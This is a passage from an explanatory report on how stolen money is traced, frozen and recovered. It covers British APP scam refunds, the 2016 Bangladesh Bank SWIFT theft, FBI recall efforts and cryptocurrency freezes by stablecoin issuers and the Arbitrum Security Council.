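Some banks were slow to act in those first minutes. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, found in its review *Proceeds of fraud* (2023) that some firms monitored payments leaving their customers' accounts but did not adequately monitor payments arriving. Such a firm would probably identify a mule only after the money had gone. Some receiving firms were also slow to respond when another bank warned them about a payment.

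The limits in the table are somewhat uncertain, partly because Lloyds may have frozen some of these accounts itself. If it did, part of the money that remained after a day was there because the bank had stopped it, and *S(t)* would fall faster without those freezes. The data also leaves out any mules that Lloyds never identified.

Banks can recover more than the limit if they also freeze the accounts that receive the money next. After an hour, about 53% of the money has left the first account. If 57% of that went on through Faster Payments, as in the whole sample, about 30% of the original sum has reached other accounts. Freezing all of those before anyone emptied them would raise the limit at one hour from 47% to 77%. That is optimistic, because the second mule probably moves the money quickly too. Westmore and Owen think that tracing the path of the money from a single fraud is close to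 impossible.

Actual recoveries are much lower. The consultancy Frontier Economics collected data from payment firms for its *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). After October 2024, receiving firms returned 16% of the value of the claims that qualified for a refund. They returned nothing in 72% of claims.

A recovery rate of 16% is close to the most that a freeze could recover one day after the payment. We'd expect roughly this rate if freezes typically took effect after a day, or if they took effect sooner but caught only part of the remaining money. However, the two figures come from different banks and different months, so the match may be a coincidence.

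The amount recovered also depended on the victim's own bank. Frontier Economics found that large banks with long experience of refunding scam victims got back 19% of the value lost, while small firms got back 5–6%. It suggests that the large banks were quicker to identify a fraud and chase the money.

### Making the banks refund the victim

Since most of the money is gone before anyone can freeze it, Britain decided to make banks refund victims. Many large banks had already signed a voluntary refund code, and in 2023 its signatories reimbursed 68% of what their customers lost to APP scams. Other firms reimbursed 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. On 7 October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made reimbursement compulsory for scams that use Faster Payments, and the Bank of England introduced similar requirements for CHAPS, the high-value transfer system.

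Under the rule, the teacher's bank must normally refund her within five business days. It may deduct an excess of up to £100. The mule's bank then owes half of the refund, so if she gets her full £10,000, each bank pays £5,000.

Refunds are compulsory up to £85,000 per claim, which covers more than 99% of eligible claims in full. A bank can refuse a customer who was too careless, unless a vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. It excludes ordinary disputes with a seller and payments to foreign accounts, crypto exchanges or other accounts the customer controls.

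As of June 2026, according to Phoebe Seers of Reuters, no other country required banks to reimburse victims of APP scams.

PSR (2026) reports that banks reimbursed £316 million in the first 18 months, to 31 March 2026, which was 88% of the value of eligible claims. But nearly a third of the 438,300 claims customers made were not eligible. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, also counts scams outside the rule, and reports that banks returned £354.3 million of the £576.4 million lost in 2025, or 61%. Frontier Economics puts reimbursement at 65% of the losses it measured, up from 54% before the rule. These percentages measure what victims got back, mostly from the banks' own funds, so they are compatible with the 16% that receiving firms returned.

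The rule also tests Florêncio and Herley's argument that dishonest customers would exploit any bank that promised to refund payments it couldn't reverse. British banks now have to make almost exactly that promise. So far they have rejected only 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam. A few firms told Frontier Economics that they suspected more invented claims but couldn't prove it, so the true figure may be higher. Still, there is no sign of the widespread abuse that the argument predicts.

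A related worry is that people who expect a refund will take less care. The PSR sees no indication of this, and points out that banks rejected only 3% of claims for carelessness. That is fairly weak evidence, because firms complained that the carelessness exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been reckless. A January 2025 survey is more reassuring, since only 24% of consumers knew the policy existed and the rest could hardly have become careless because of it.

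### Did thieves end up with less?

The rule gave both banks a reason to stop future scam payments, and thieves probably ended up with less money, at least from the kinds of scam it covers.

Frontier Economics, which the PSR commissioned, compared the first year of the rule with April to December 2023. It counted scams by the date of the payment and adjusted for the time of year. Losses were about 21% lower, or £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent through Faster Payments fell from £181 to £116, so the drop didn't come from people sending less money.

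Before the rule, victims would have borne 46% of the £73 million and banks 54%. The table adds the effect of the higher reimbursement rate and the banks' extra spending on prevention and administration. It excludes money the banks recovered.

| Change per year | Fewer losses | Higher reimbursement | Extra costs | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Victims | +£34m | +£39m | £0 | +£73m |
| Banks | +£39m | −£39m | −£44m to −£56m | −£44m to −£56m |
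| Thieves | −£73m | £0 | £0 | −£73m |

If the estimate is right, the rule cut thieves' income (the "fewer losses" column) by nearly twice as much as it shifted from victims to banks (the "higher reimbursement" column).

The best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that fraud fell most at the firms that had received the most scam money. Receiving banks had generally paid nothing towards refunds before the rule, so these firms had the most to lose from it. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52–94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most, and some didn't cut them at all.

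One firm that hadn't signed the old code expected its annual losses to rise to £15–20 million. Its chief executive led a review, and the firm began holding suspicious payments for investigation and monitoring incoming money more closely. It told Frontier Economics that its losses were about half the forecast.

Part of this pattern has other explanations. Firms with very high fraud rates had the most room to improve, and they were under pressure from supervisors anyway. Britain also extended Confirmation of Payee, a service that checks whether the name the customer typed matches the account, in October 2023 and again in October 2024. The largest banks had been using it since 2020, so the extensions probably explain only a little of the fall.

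The rule took effect for every firm at the same time, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison. It concludes that the rule was at least partly responsible for the fall. When the PSR announced the results, it attributed the whole fall to the policy.

The banks' own figures seem to contradict this. Payment Expert (2026) reports that UK Finance counted a 19% rise in APP losses in 2025. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* puts the total at its highest since 2021. Ruth Ray, UK Finance's head of economic crime, writes in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that reimbursement is important but isn't stopping the fraud. She wants the regulator Ofcom to put stronger duties on social media companies. Many scams do start on social media, but UK Finance's members pay the refunds, so they would benefit if the platforms took on more of the burden.

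Much of the disagreement arises because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, according to a firm that represents such victims, so many of the investment scams in UK Finance's total for 2025 probably happened before the rule began. When Frontier Economics arranged its own data by claim date and left out investment scams, the two sources broadly agreed.

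That explains the contradiction, but the evidence is incomplete. To compare like with like, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months, which excludes many of the investment scams that Payment Expert identifies as the main cause of the rise in 2025. Frontier Economics thinks it plausible that investment scams fell as well, because banks have a strong incentive to stop large losses. If they fell in proportion, the reduction would be £91 million a year. But these may be the hardest scams to prevent, because a victim who believes in an investment will argue with a bank that tries to stop her.

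Frontier Economics had no data on how much banks recovered before the rule, which adds another uncertainty. If banks recovered 16% of the money in both periods, the £73 million fall in losses would have left thieves with about £61 million less. For thieves' takings not to have fallen, banks would have had to recover about a third of the money before the rule, twice the later rate. That seems unlikely, because receiving banks had less reason to freeze money before they had to share the cost of refunds.

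Thieves may have regained some of the £61 million by other routes. They care whether the victim's bank blocks the payment, not whether the victim gets a refund. The rule doesn't require refunds for payments to foreign accounts, so banks have less reason to block them. Losses to international APP scams were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Most people Frontier Economics interviewed believed fraudsters were adapting to the new controls.

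Scam payments to crypto exchanges grew even more, from about £59 million to £153 million. But they had been growing since the spring of 2023, months before the PSR finalised the rule. Many of them are also already in the data behind the £73 million, so subtracting them again would count them twice.

The international scams are mostly a separate loss. If the rule caused the entire £39 million increase and banks recovered none of it, thieves would be only about £22 million a year worse off. Frontier Economics estimates that the overall result, including banks' extra costs and an allowance for scams that victims haven't reported yet, is between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million a year. It considers a benefit more likely, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. A formal consultation on the policy is due in December 2026, according to the PSR's *APP scams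 policy roadmap* (2026).

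## Cross-border wires and the attempt to freeze them, 2016–2026

Britain's refund rule excludes payments to foreign accounts, which are also harder to take back. In February 2016, hackers sent $81 million from the reserves of Bangladesh's central bank to four accounts in Manila. Most of the money sat in those accounts over a long weekend, and most of it is still missing ten years later.

### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

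Bangladesh Bank keeps dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and pays from it by sending orders over SWIFT. Hackers stole from this account after getting into Bangladesh Bank's computers with emails that looked like job applications. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes the theft to a North Korean team.

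Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019) gives the most detailed account of the theft. It opened a lawsuit in New York against Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the bank that received the $81 million. RCBC denies the accusations and sued Bangladesh Bank for defamation. The times and amounts in the complaint are probably more reliable than its claims about who knew what.

On the evening of Thursday 4 February, after Bangladesh Bank had closed for the weekend, the hackers sent 36 orders worth nearly $1 billion. All but one lacked the name of an intermediary bank, so the New York Fed rejected them. The hackers added the missing details and sent 34 of them again. According to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016), the Fed then paid four orders it had blocked hours earlier. It also paid the one order that had been complete from the start, for $20 million to an account in Sri Lanka.

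Luck helped stop the rest. RCBC's branch was on Jupiter Street, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker under American sanctions. The Daily Star's *How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist* credits the shared name with helping to save most of the money.

The total in the table comes from the American indictment, as reported in Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*. The amount still missing is close to the $66.4 million the Daily Observer reported in August 2026.

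| What happened to the money | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---:|---:|
| The New York Fed didn't pay it | $850m | 89% |
| It went to Sri Lanka and came back | $20m | 2% |
| It went to Manila and came back | $15m | 2% |
| It went to Manila and is still missing | $66m | 7% |
| Total ordered | $951m | 100% |

Bangladesh Bank recovered about 35% of the money that left New York, but only 19% of the part that went to Manila.

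### How three weekends delayed the recall

The weekend is Friday and Saturday in Bangladesh but Saturday and Sunday in New York and Manila. RCBC was also closed on the Monday for Chinese New Year.

| Day | Dhaka | New York | Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February | Closed when the orders began | Open, pays five orders | Closed for the night |
| Friday 5 February | Weekend | Open | Open, the money arrives |
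| Saturday 6 February | Weekend | Weekend | Weekend |
| Sunday 7 February | Open | Weekend | Weekend |
| Monday 8 February | Open, asks RCBC to stop payment | Open | Holiday |
| Tuesday 9 February | Open | Open | Open, most of the money leaves |

Tuesday was the first day after the theft when banks in all three cities were open. The hackers had also disabled the printer that normally printed Bangladesh Bank's payment orders, so the bank's staff were less likely to notice the theft when they came back.

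Bangladesh Bank believes that the thieves chose the date because of the Manila holiday as well as the weekends. They probably chose a Thursday evening deliberately. But they only began moving towards the bank's SWIFT system on 29 January, so 4 February was the first Thursday they could have used, and the holiday may have been a coincidence.

The thieves had certainly prepared the accounts. In May 2015, nearly nine months before the theft, someone opened five US dollar accounts at RCBC in false names, with $500 in each. Nobody used them until the stolen money arrived. Rifkin had also arranged to buy his diamonds before he stole anything.

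On Friday afternoon, $22.7 million moved from one of these accounts to another that the branch had opened thirteen minutes earlier. RCBC's settlement staff noticed the large payments into dormant accounts, and the bank put a hold on them at about 7 p.m. The branch manager, Maia Deguito, told her superiors that the customers were wealthy casino clients who had been expecting the money. Bangladesh Bank alleges that a senior executive then had the hold lifted, at most 45 minutes after it began. That left $58.2 million, or 72% of the $81 million, in the accounts without a hold until Tuesday.

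Bangladesh Bank sent its stop requests shortly after five on Monday afternoon. They covered three of the four accounts, and it didn't send one for the fourth until Wednesday. RCBC had logged off SWIFT on Sunday morning. Bangladesh Bank suspects that somebody did this to avoid the requests, though a bank might also log off before a holiday. The complaint gives this timetable for Tuesday:

| Time in Manila | Event | Left in the four accounts |
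|---|---|---:|
| 9:11 | RCBC logs on and receives the requests | $58.2m |
| 10:24 | Staff move $15.2m to another account | $43.0m |
| 10:59 | Settlement staff start forwarding the requests to the branch | $43.0m |
| 11:19–11:37 | Staff move nearly all the rest | $0.07m |
| 15:31 | RCBC freezes the accounts | $0.07m |

Weekends and time zones had delayed the recall by several days, but it still arrived more than an hour before any of the $58.2 million moved. RCBC could have saved all of that money by freezing the accounts at once. It didn't, and had only $68,000 left to return. It returned that a week later, according to BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist*.

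Much of the money was still at RCBC on Tuesday evening, in accounts that the requests hadn't named. According to Bangladesh Bank, RCBC told it that evening that the "remaining proceeds" were on hold, but not how little remained or where the rest had gone. So Bangladesh Bank didn't know which other accounts to ask about.

A Philippine court convicted Deguito of money laundering in 2019. The case is unusual because she helped the thieves from inside the receiving bank. A bank trying to recall a transfer is normally racing only against outsiders.

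### The payment that came back

The $20 million went to Pan Asia Banking Corporation in Sri Lanka, for a customer called the "Shalika Fundation". Bank staff noticed the misspelling and thought the payment unusually large. They held it for review and sent it back.

Staff at both banks noticed that something was wrong. Pan Asia held the money until it had checked, but RCBC's managers accepted the branch's explanation and released the money. The thieves used the same method on the same day at both banks, so the outcomes differed mostly because of what the receiving banks did. The spelling mistake also helped Pan Asia, and a better-written order might have got through.

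### Casinos as the exit

The thieves in Manila used casinos to turn the wires into portable wealth, much as Anderson had predicted. Philrem, a money transfer company, changed almost all the stolen dollars into pesos and passed them on. Bangladesh Bank traces about $29 million to the Solaire casino and $21 million to a company with gambling interests at another casino. Philrem says it delivered another $31 million in cash, but the people involved gave conflicting accounts of how much there was and who received it.

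At Solaire, a group of gamblers received the money as chips and played from 5 February to 10 March. When the casino stopped them, it confiscated chips and cash worth 109 million pesos, about 8% of the 1,365 million it had received.

At the time, the Philippines' money-laundering law covered banks but not casinos. Bank records showed money going to the casino, but chips could then change hands at the tables without any bank knowing, and a player who left with cash could say he had won it. The money therefore became hard to trace at about the same point that the banks lost the power to freeze it.

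The Philippine Congress extended the law to casinos in 2017. Most of what Bangladesh Bank has recovered from the Philippines came from one casino owner, who gave up about $15 million. The total returned by November 2016 was $15.25 million, according to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016).

### Why a recall across borders is only a request

RCBC had no account at the New York Fed, so the dollars had to pass through correspondent banks, which were American banks where RCBC did have accounts. The hackers' orders named specific correspondents, according to the American criminal complaint quoted in PYMNTS's *Anatomy Of A Bank Heist, SWIFT-ly Done By Phishers*. For the $25 million payment, the New York Fed debited Bangladesh Bank and sent the money to Citibank. Citibank credited RCBC's account in New York, and RCBC credited the false customer in Manila.

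To undo the payment, each bank would have to reverse its own step. Citibank could ask RCBC to return the money, but it had no power over an account in Manila. If Citibank had taken $25 million from RCBC's account in New York, RCBC would have borne the loss unless it could still debit its customer.

The receiving bank also has to obey its own country's law. RCBC's executives told the Philippine Senate that bank secrecy prevented them from saying whether they had followed the procedure for stopping payments. Bangladesh Bank answers that the account holders didn't exist, so RCBC had no customers' secrets to protect. This is a good argument, but it would have been harder to make on the Tuesday morning, before anyone had established that the names were false.

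Even an honest bank has reason to be careful about returning money. Suppose an importer in Ohio pays $500,000 to a supplier in Hong Kong, regrets the deal and tells his bank that the payment was fraudulent. If the Hong Kong bank returns the money, the supplier may sue it. The Hong Kong bank may therefore demand a letter of indemnity from the Ohio bank before it does anything. British banks had standing arrangements to indemnify one another, which made recalls faster. A foreign bank may want to negotiate each letter separately, and may trust it less if enforcing it would mean suing abroad. Unless the bank freezes the account first, a thief can withdraw the money while the banks negotiate.

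Public authorities are in much the same position abroad. Fortune (2016) reported in August that the New York Fed had written to the Philippine central bank in June to urge it to help. Bangladesh Bank officials thought the letter contributed to RCBC's record fine of 1 billion pesos ($21 million), but none of the fine went to Bangladesh.

In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC. The police could not say when the money would arrive or whether RCBC had acknowledged the order, according to The Financial Express (2025). The stolen funds left RCBC long ago, so the bank would have to pay mostly from its own money, and the thieves would keep what they stole. The Bangladeshi police haven't finished their investigation, and the news site bdnews24 (2026) counts a hundred postponements of their report.

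### Business email compromise and the Kill Chain

Companies lose money abroad more often through business email compromise. A fraudster takes over or imitates an email account that the victim trusts, then sends false payment instructions. A firm might receive new bank details from what looks like a regular supplier, pay a $200,000 invoice to that account, and discover the fraud when the real supplier asks for its money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* records 24,768 complaints of this kind and losses of $3.05 billion, an average of about $123,000 per complaint.

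The FBI tries to stop such money through its Financial Fraud Kill Chain, which a team at its Internet Crime Complaint Center has run since February 2018. It works like this:

1. The victim asks her bank for a recall and files a complaint. If the money went to an American account, the team asks the receiving bank for a freeze.
2. If the team learns at this stage that the money has already moved to another account, it asks for a freeze there too. The FBI calls this move a "second hop".
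3. If the money is abroad, the team works with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, FBI agents posted overseas and foreign police.
4. The receiving bank or the foreign authorities decide whether to freeze the account under their own law.

The team can follow money through a second transfer, which an ordinary recall cannot do. This would have been useful in Manila, where the money had moved to other accounts in the same bank. But the team has to be told where the money went, and in Manila RCBC did not disclose that.

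In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri wired $1.3 million to an account named in a fake email from a title company. The team had the account frozen and found that other victims had paid into it. The account's owner was also a victim, and fraudsters had told him to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The team started an international case for that money, but the FBI doesn't give the result.

The freeze also protected a later victim. In April a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and contacted the bank in Oregon, which recalled the payment.

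Fraudsters can make the team's work harder by splitting the money. The FBI reports that a thief who takes over an account may send 50 or more payments at once to accounts at several banks. Each receiving bank then has to act before its share of the money leaves.

### What the team froze in 2025

The FBI gives totals for all cases and for domestic ones, so we can work out most of the international figures by subtraction:

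| Cases | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen | Average attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $833m | $507m | 61% | $233,000 |
| International | 326 | $331m | $172m | 52% | $1,015,000 |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164m | $679m | 58% | $298,000 |

The subtraction is valid only if the "losses" on the FBI's page about domestic cases mean the same as the "attempted theft" in its annual report. If they do, sending money abroad reduced the share frozen by nine percentage points, which seems surprisingly little after the Bangladesh case.

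The true disadvantage could be larger. The average international case involved more than four times as much money as the average domestic one, so the team may take on only the biggest foreign cases, or those in countries where it expects help. A few cases could also change the international rate a lot, since one successful freeze of $50 million would account for 15 points of it.

Domestic cases are also selected. The FBI says that banks can freeze funds after an alert if a complaint meets "certain reporting criteria", and a victim who complains months later has little chance of a freeze. This may explain why the American rate is so high, at 61%, when in the British figures less than 15% of the money remained in the first account after a day. The size of the payments probably also matters, since a mule can spend £532 more easily than $233,000.

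Freezing money also doesn't by itself return it to victims. In the Missouri case, several victims had paid into one account, so someone would have to decide who owned what was left. The FBI's figures don't include how much victims eventually received.

The $679 million is only about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025. Most victims' money never came within the team's reach, partly because $11.4 billion of the losses involved cryptocurrency. Excluding those losses, the share is still only about 7%, and even that is probably slightly too high, because some victims who lost cryptocurrency had first sent a bank transfer that the team could have frozen.

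## Cryptocurrency as an exit, and who can still freeze it, 2014–2026

Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, wanted irreversible payments as a protection against fraud. Nakamoto argued in 2008 that because banks can reverse payments, merchants have to be wary of their customers and ask them for more information than they would otherwise need. Payments that were computationally impractical to reverse would protect sellers, and buyers could use escrow, where a third party holds the money until the goods arrive.

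E-gold had promised sellers much the same thing, but unlike Bitcoin, it had a company running it, so the American government had someone to prosecute.

### Why nobody can recall a bitcoin

Suppose a dentist owns one bitcoin. She controls it with a secret key, a long number that lets her sign orders to move the coin. A thief copies the key from her laptop and sends the coin to his own address. His order passes the checks made by the thousands of computers that keep copies of Bitcoin's ledger, because the signature is valid and nobody has already spent the coin.

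Computers compete to extend the ledger, and about every ten minutes one of them adds a block of new transfers. Producing a block takes an enormous amount of computation, and each block builds on the one before. To erase the theft, the dentist would have to redo the work for the block that contains it and for every later block, faster than the rest of the network adds new ones. After about an hour, almost no one could do this. Her bank can't recall the coin either, because there is no receiving bank.

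A stolen Bitcoin key lets a thief move money irreversibly, which Florêncio and Herley thought no bank could let a password do. These thefts don't bankrupt a bank, because no bank has promised to refund the owner.

Anyone can follow the coin from address to address on the public ledger, but the addresses have no names attached. The dentist usually learns who controls one only if the coin reaches a company that has checked its customer's identity.

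### Where a company can still step in

Most people buy cryptocurrency from an exchange, a company that trades it for ordinary money. The exchange can delay the purchase or stop the coins from leaving, but once it has sent them to an address outside its control, it can't bring them back. If the bank then recalled the customer's payment, the loss would shift to the exchange, which has already delivered the coins. The same is true when a mule buys coins with a debit card.

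The best time to act is therefore before the customer pays. In Operation Level Up, the FBI looks for people who are putting money into fake cryptocurrency investments and warns them. In 2025 it warned 3,780 people, 78% of whom didn't know they were being cheated. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each, though it's hard to know how much they would otherwise have sent. Americans still reported $7.2 billion in losses to this kind of fraud that year.

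A stablecoin is a token pegged to a currency, usually the dollar. The company Tether has issued the largest one, USDT, since 2014. Stablecoins move on public networks, but the issuer controls their code and can block an address even after stolen tokens reach it. The thief then can't move the tokens, even with the private key.

Getting the value back takes a second step. Coin Insider's *U.S. Justice Department Seeks Forfeiture of Over $1.1 Billion* describes this step for USDC, a stablecoin from the company Circle. Circle told investigators that it can't move blocked tokens out of a thief's address, but it can issue new ones to the American government once a court orders the forfeiture. If the old tokens stay blocked for good, the dollars that backed them can presumably back the new ones.

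Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT and returned about 1.2 billion by issuing replacements, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). That is about 17%, which understates what victims will eventually get because Tether had frozen over 1.5 billion of the total only days earlier, and some of the rest belonged to sanctions targets rather than thieves.

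The last chance to freeze the stolen funds is at the off-ramp, the service where the thief converts his coins into ordinary money. This is often another exchange. Once he deposits the coins there, the exchange controls them and can freeze his balance much as a bank would. But it has to recognise the coins as stolen before it pays him, and be willing to act.

| Who can act | What it can do | What it can't do |
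|---|---|---|
| Exchange where ordinary money enters | Delay the purchase or stop coins leaving | Bring back coins that have left |
| Stablecoin issuer | Block its own tokens at an address, then issue replacements | Freeze bitcoin or ether |
| Off-ramp | Freeze coins a customer has deposited | Freeze coins that never arrive, or take back money it has paid out |

### Bybit: visible but out of reach

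On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a large exchange. Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed a North Korean group. The thieves had already converted some of the stolen funds to bitcoin and other assets and spread them across thousands of addresses. The FBI published about 50 of these addresses and asked exchanges and other companies to block transactions connected to them.

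Bybit had started its own search, according to CoinDesk's *Bybit Declares ‘War on Lazarus’* (2025). Bybit offered 5% of any money frozen to whoever reported the address. Its website was already tracking 6,338 addresses, and $42.3 million had been stopped.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, then published counts of the stolen money, which he put at $1.4 billion, or about 500,000 ether. Two ForkLog articles (2025) reported his figures, one for March and the other for April. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* gives a figure from Bybit's website without a clear date.

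| Date of count | Still traceable | Lost to view | Frozen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 February 2025 | not given | not given | 3% |
| 4 March 2025 | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 21 April 2025 | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |
| Undated | not given | over 60% | not given |

By 4 March, eleven days after the theft, the thieves had converted 83% of the ether to bitcoin and spread it over 6,954 wallets. Only 23% of the money was frozen or no longer traceable, so at least 60% must have been still traceable after conversion.

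Bybit's investigators had much more time than a British bank chasing money through a mule's account, since they could still trace more than two thirds of the ether after two months. But the frozen share rose by less than one percentage point in the seven weeks between the March and April counts, mostly because they had no one with the power to freeze the coins they were tracing.

Bybit (2026) reported in August that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that more than 28 exchanges and custodians had frozen about $30.5 million more. These sums together are between 5% and 6% of the theft. An American court has ordered the unidentified people who hold some of the stolen assets not to move them, but the order will do little if they control their own keys and ignore it.

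These figures come from Bybit, the victim, which had reason to sound hopeful about tracing. Investigators may also later find the money described as "lost to view".

### Binance: nearly half stopped

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that the FBI blamed the same North Korean group. But Yeni Safak's *FBI* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying, "We don't know if it's North Korea."

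This time the stablecoin issuers made a big difference. Tether says it froze its $1.5 billion within 30 minutes. EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) reports that, according to Ari Redbord of the tracing company TRM Labs, Tether and Circle had blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly the first hour. On 23 November, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced a lawsuit to forfeit more than $1.1 billion in USDC.

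The department gives a higher total, saying it has helped freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to The Korea Times' *US takes action to recover over $1.1 bil. in cryptocurrency* (2026). That is about 46% of the amount stolen, compared with less than 4% at Bybit two months after the theft there. The department's figure combines frozen, seized and returned money, so it doesn't show how much Binance has got back.

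Most of the difference probably comes from what the two exchanges held. Bybit lost ether, which, like bitcoin and XRP, has no issuer that can freeze it. At Binance, Tether's $1.5 billion and the $1.1 billion in USDC make up about nine tenths of the department's total. Realtid's *Domstol fryser miljarder efter historiens största kryptokupp* reports that Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the tracing company Elliptic, estimated in early November that about $3.3 billion remained in bitcoin, ether and XRP.

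The FBI saw the Binance thieves convert the stolen funds mainly into ether. No issuer can freeze ether, so this is some evidence that the thieves planned around freezes. But the Bybit thieves converted ether into bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze either, so thieves evidently also convert for other reasons.

The issuers froze the money in about an hour, but returning it takes much longer. Robinson expected the issuers to want a clear legal basis before replacing any tokens, which could take weeks or months. On 18 November a court in Abu Dhabi issued a worldwide freezing order of up to $6.5 billion against the unidentified hackers. It also told 18 companies, none accused of wrongdoing, to keep the stolen assets frozen. VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority* found that about $825 million was covered by both this order and the American forfeiture case. If the two conflict, the companies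 must follow the American orders.

Binance's customers didn't have to wait for the recovery efforts. IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) reports that the exchange set aside more than $6.34 billion of company funds to replace the stolen assets and had covered about 95% of their value within three days. This reimbursement took nothing from the thieves. Even if Binance gets back the whole $2.9 billion, they will still have about $3.4 billion, minus laundering costs.

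The theft from Binance was nearly twice the total stolen across the whole cryptocurrency business in 2025. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026), a security vendor's study, put that total at $3.4 billion and counted about $1.1 billion more in early 2026. It attributes about 60% of the 2025 losses, but only 12% of the incidents, to North Korea.

An ordinary victim is unlikely to get half her money frozen. The 181,565 people who reported cryptocurrency losses to the FBI in 2025 lost an average of about $63,000. Many had sent the coins themselves to what they thought was an investment. A stablecoin issuer that can freeze coins within 30 minutes is little help to a victim who still thinks her investment is making money.

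### When a network changes its own ledger

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, but the people who run a cryptocurrency's network can agree to change its rules. Those who run Ethereum, the network that uses ether, did this after a theft in 2016.

The DAO was an investment fund that existed as code on Ethereum and let investors vote on how to spend their money. In June 2016 a thief used a flaw in the code to take about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, out of the main fund. The code happened to lock up the ether for several weeks before the thief could spend it. Ethereum's developers used this time to write new software that moved The DAO's ether, including the stolen part, to a contract from which investors could withdraw it.

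Most of the network adopted the new software in July, but a minority kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, on which the thief still had his ether. A split like this is called a fork. So the finality of a payment depends partly on whether enough people keep running software that treats it as final.

In practice they nearly always do. The DAO held about 14% of all ether, so a large part of the network had a stake in undoing the theft, and the stolen ether had not been moved. After the Bybit theft, some people wanted another reversal, but it didn't happen. By then many more businesses depended on the ledger, and the thieves had quickly moved the coins. Rewinding the ledger would also have undone honest people's trades.

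Three Stanford researchers, Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh, proposed a more orderly method in 2022. They designed tokens that would stay reversible for a short time after each transfer:

1. A victim asks for a reversal before the dispute period ends.
2. A panel of judges decides whether her evidence justifies a freeze. If the thief has already passed the tokens on, the code follows them and freezes them in the later accounts.
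3. The judges hear the case and either return the tokens or release them.
4. If nobody objects in time, the transfer becomes final.

This resembles Anderson's proposal for provisional payments, with judges in place of banks and a much shorter wait than his 90 days. Victims who noticed the theft after the dispute period would get nothing. The scheme would also apply only to tokens built this way, so if a thief swapped them for ether in time, whoever accepted them would bear the loss. Anyone selling ether would therefore have good reason to wait until the dispute period was over.

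### The Arbitrum freezes

In April 2026 the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum with cheaper transactions, took stolen money back directly from a thief's address. The thief had stolen $292 million from a cryptocurrency service called Kelp DAO, and about $70 million of it, in ether, was on Arbitrum. Any nine of the council's twelve members can change the network's core software immediately.

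Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council moved 30,766 ether out of the thief's address without learning the thief's secret key. The council briefly changed the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, so that the contract would accept an order as if it came from the thief's address. It then sent the ether to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release it, and restored the contract.

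Arbitrum's token holders voted by 90.96% to release the ether for the victims of the theft, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). But a court order blocked the release. Victims of North Korean terrorism held unpaid American court judgments against the country, and their lawyers argued that the ether had become North Korean property when the hackers stole it, a claim that investors in Kelp DAO could reasonably dispute. Index.vn's *Manhattan court allows transfer of $71 million in ETH* reports that the court later let the ether move to Aave, a lending service affected by the theft, without deciding who owned it.

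The council used its power again within hours of the Binance theft, on 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum DAO Vote Could Return 8,426 ETH and 74.56 Million ARB* describes a vote on returning them, due to end on 4 December. Binance has promised to cover claims against the council and Arbitrum's other organisations, without limit. This promise is much like the letters of indemnity that foreign banks may demand before they return a wire.

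### Whether anyone should have this power

Many people use cryptocurrency because they don't want a bank or government to be able to take their money. Replying to the council's announcement, Robby Greenfield of tokedex.org called the April freeze the right decision but pointed out that the council had shown it could act in the name of any address that uses the contract. The council removed the function afterwards, but nothing stops it from restoring it for some other purpose. Others asked for written rules on who may request a freeze, what evidence the council needs, and what would happen in a less obvious case.

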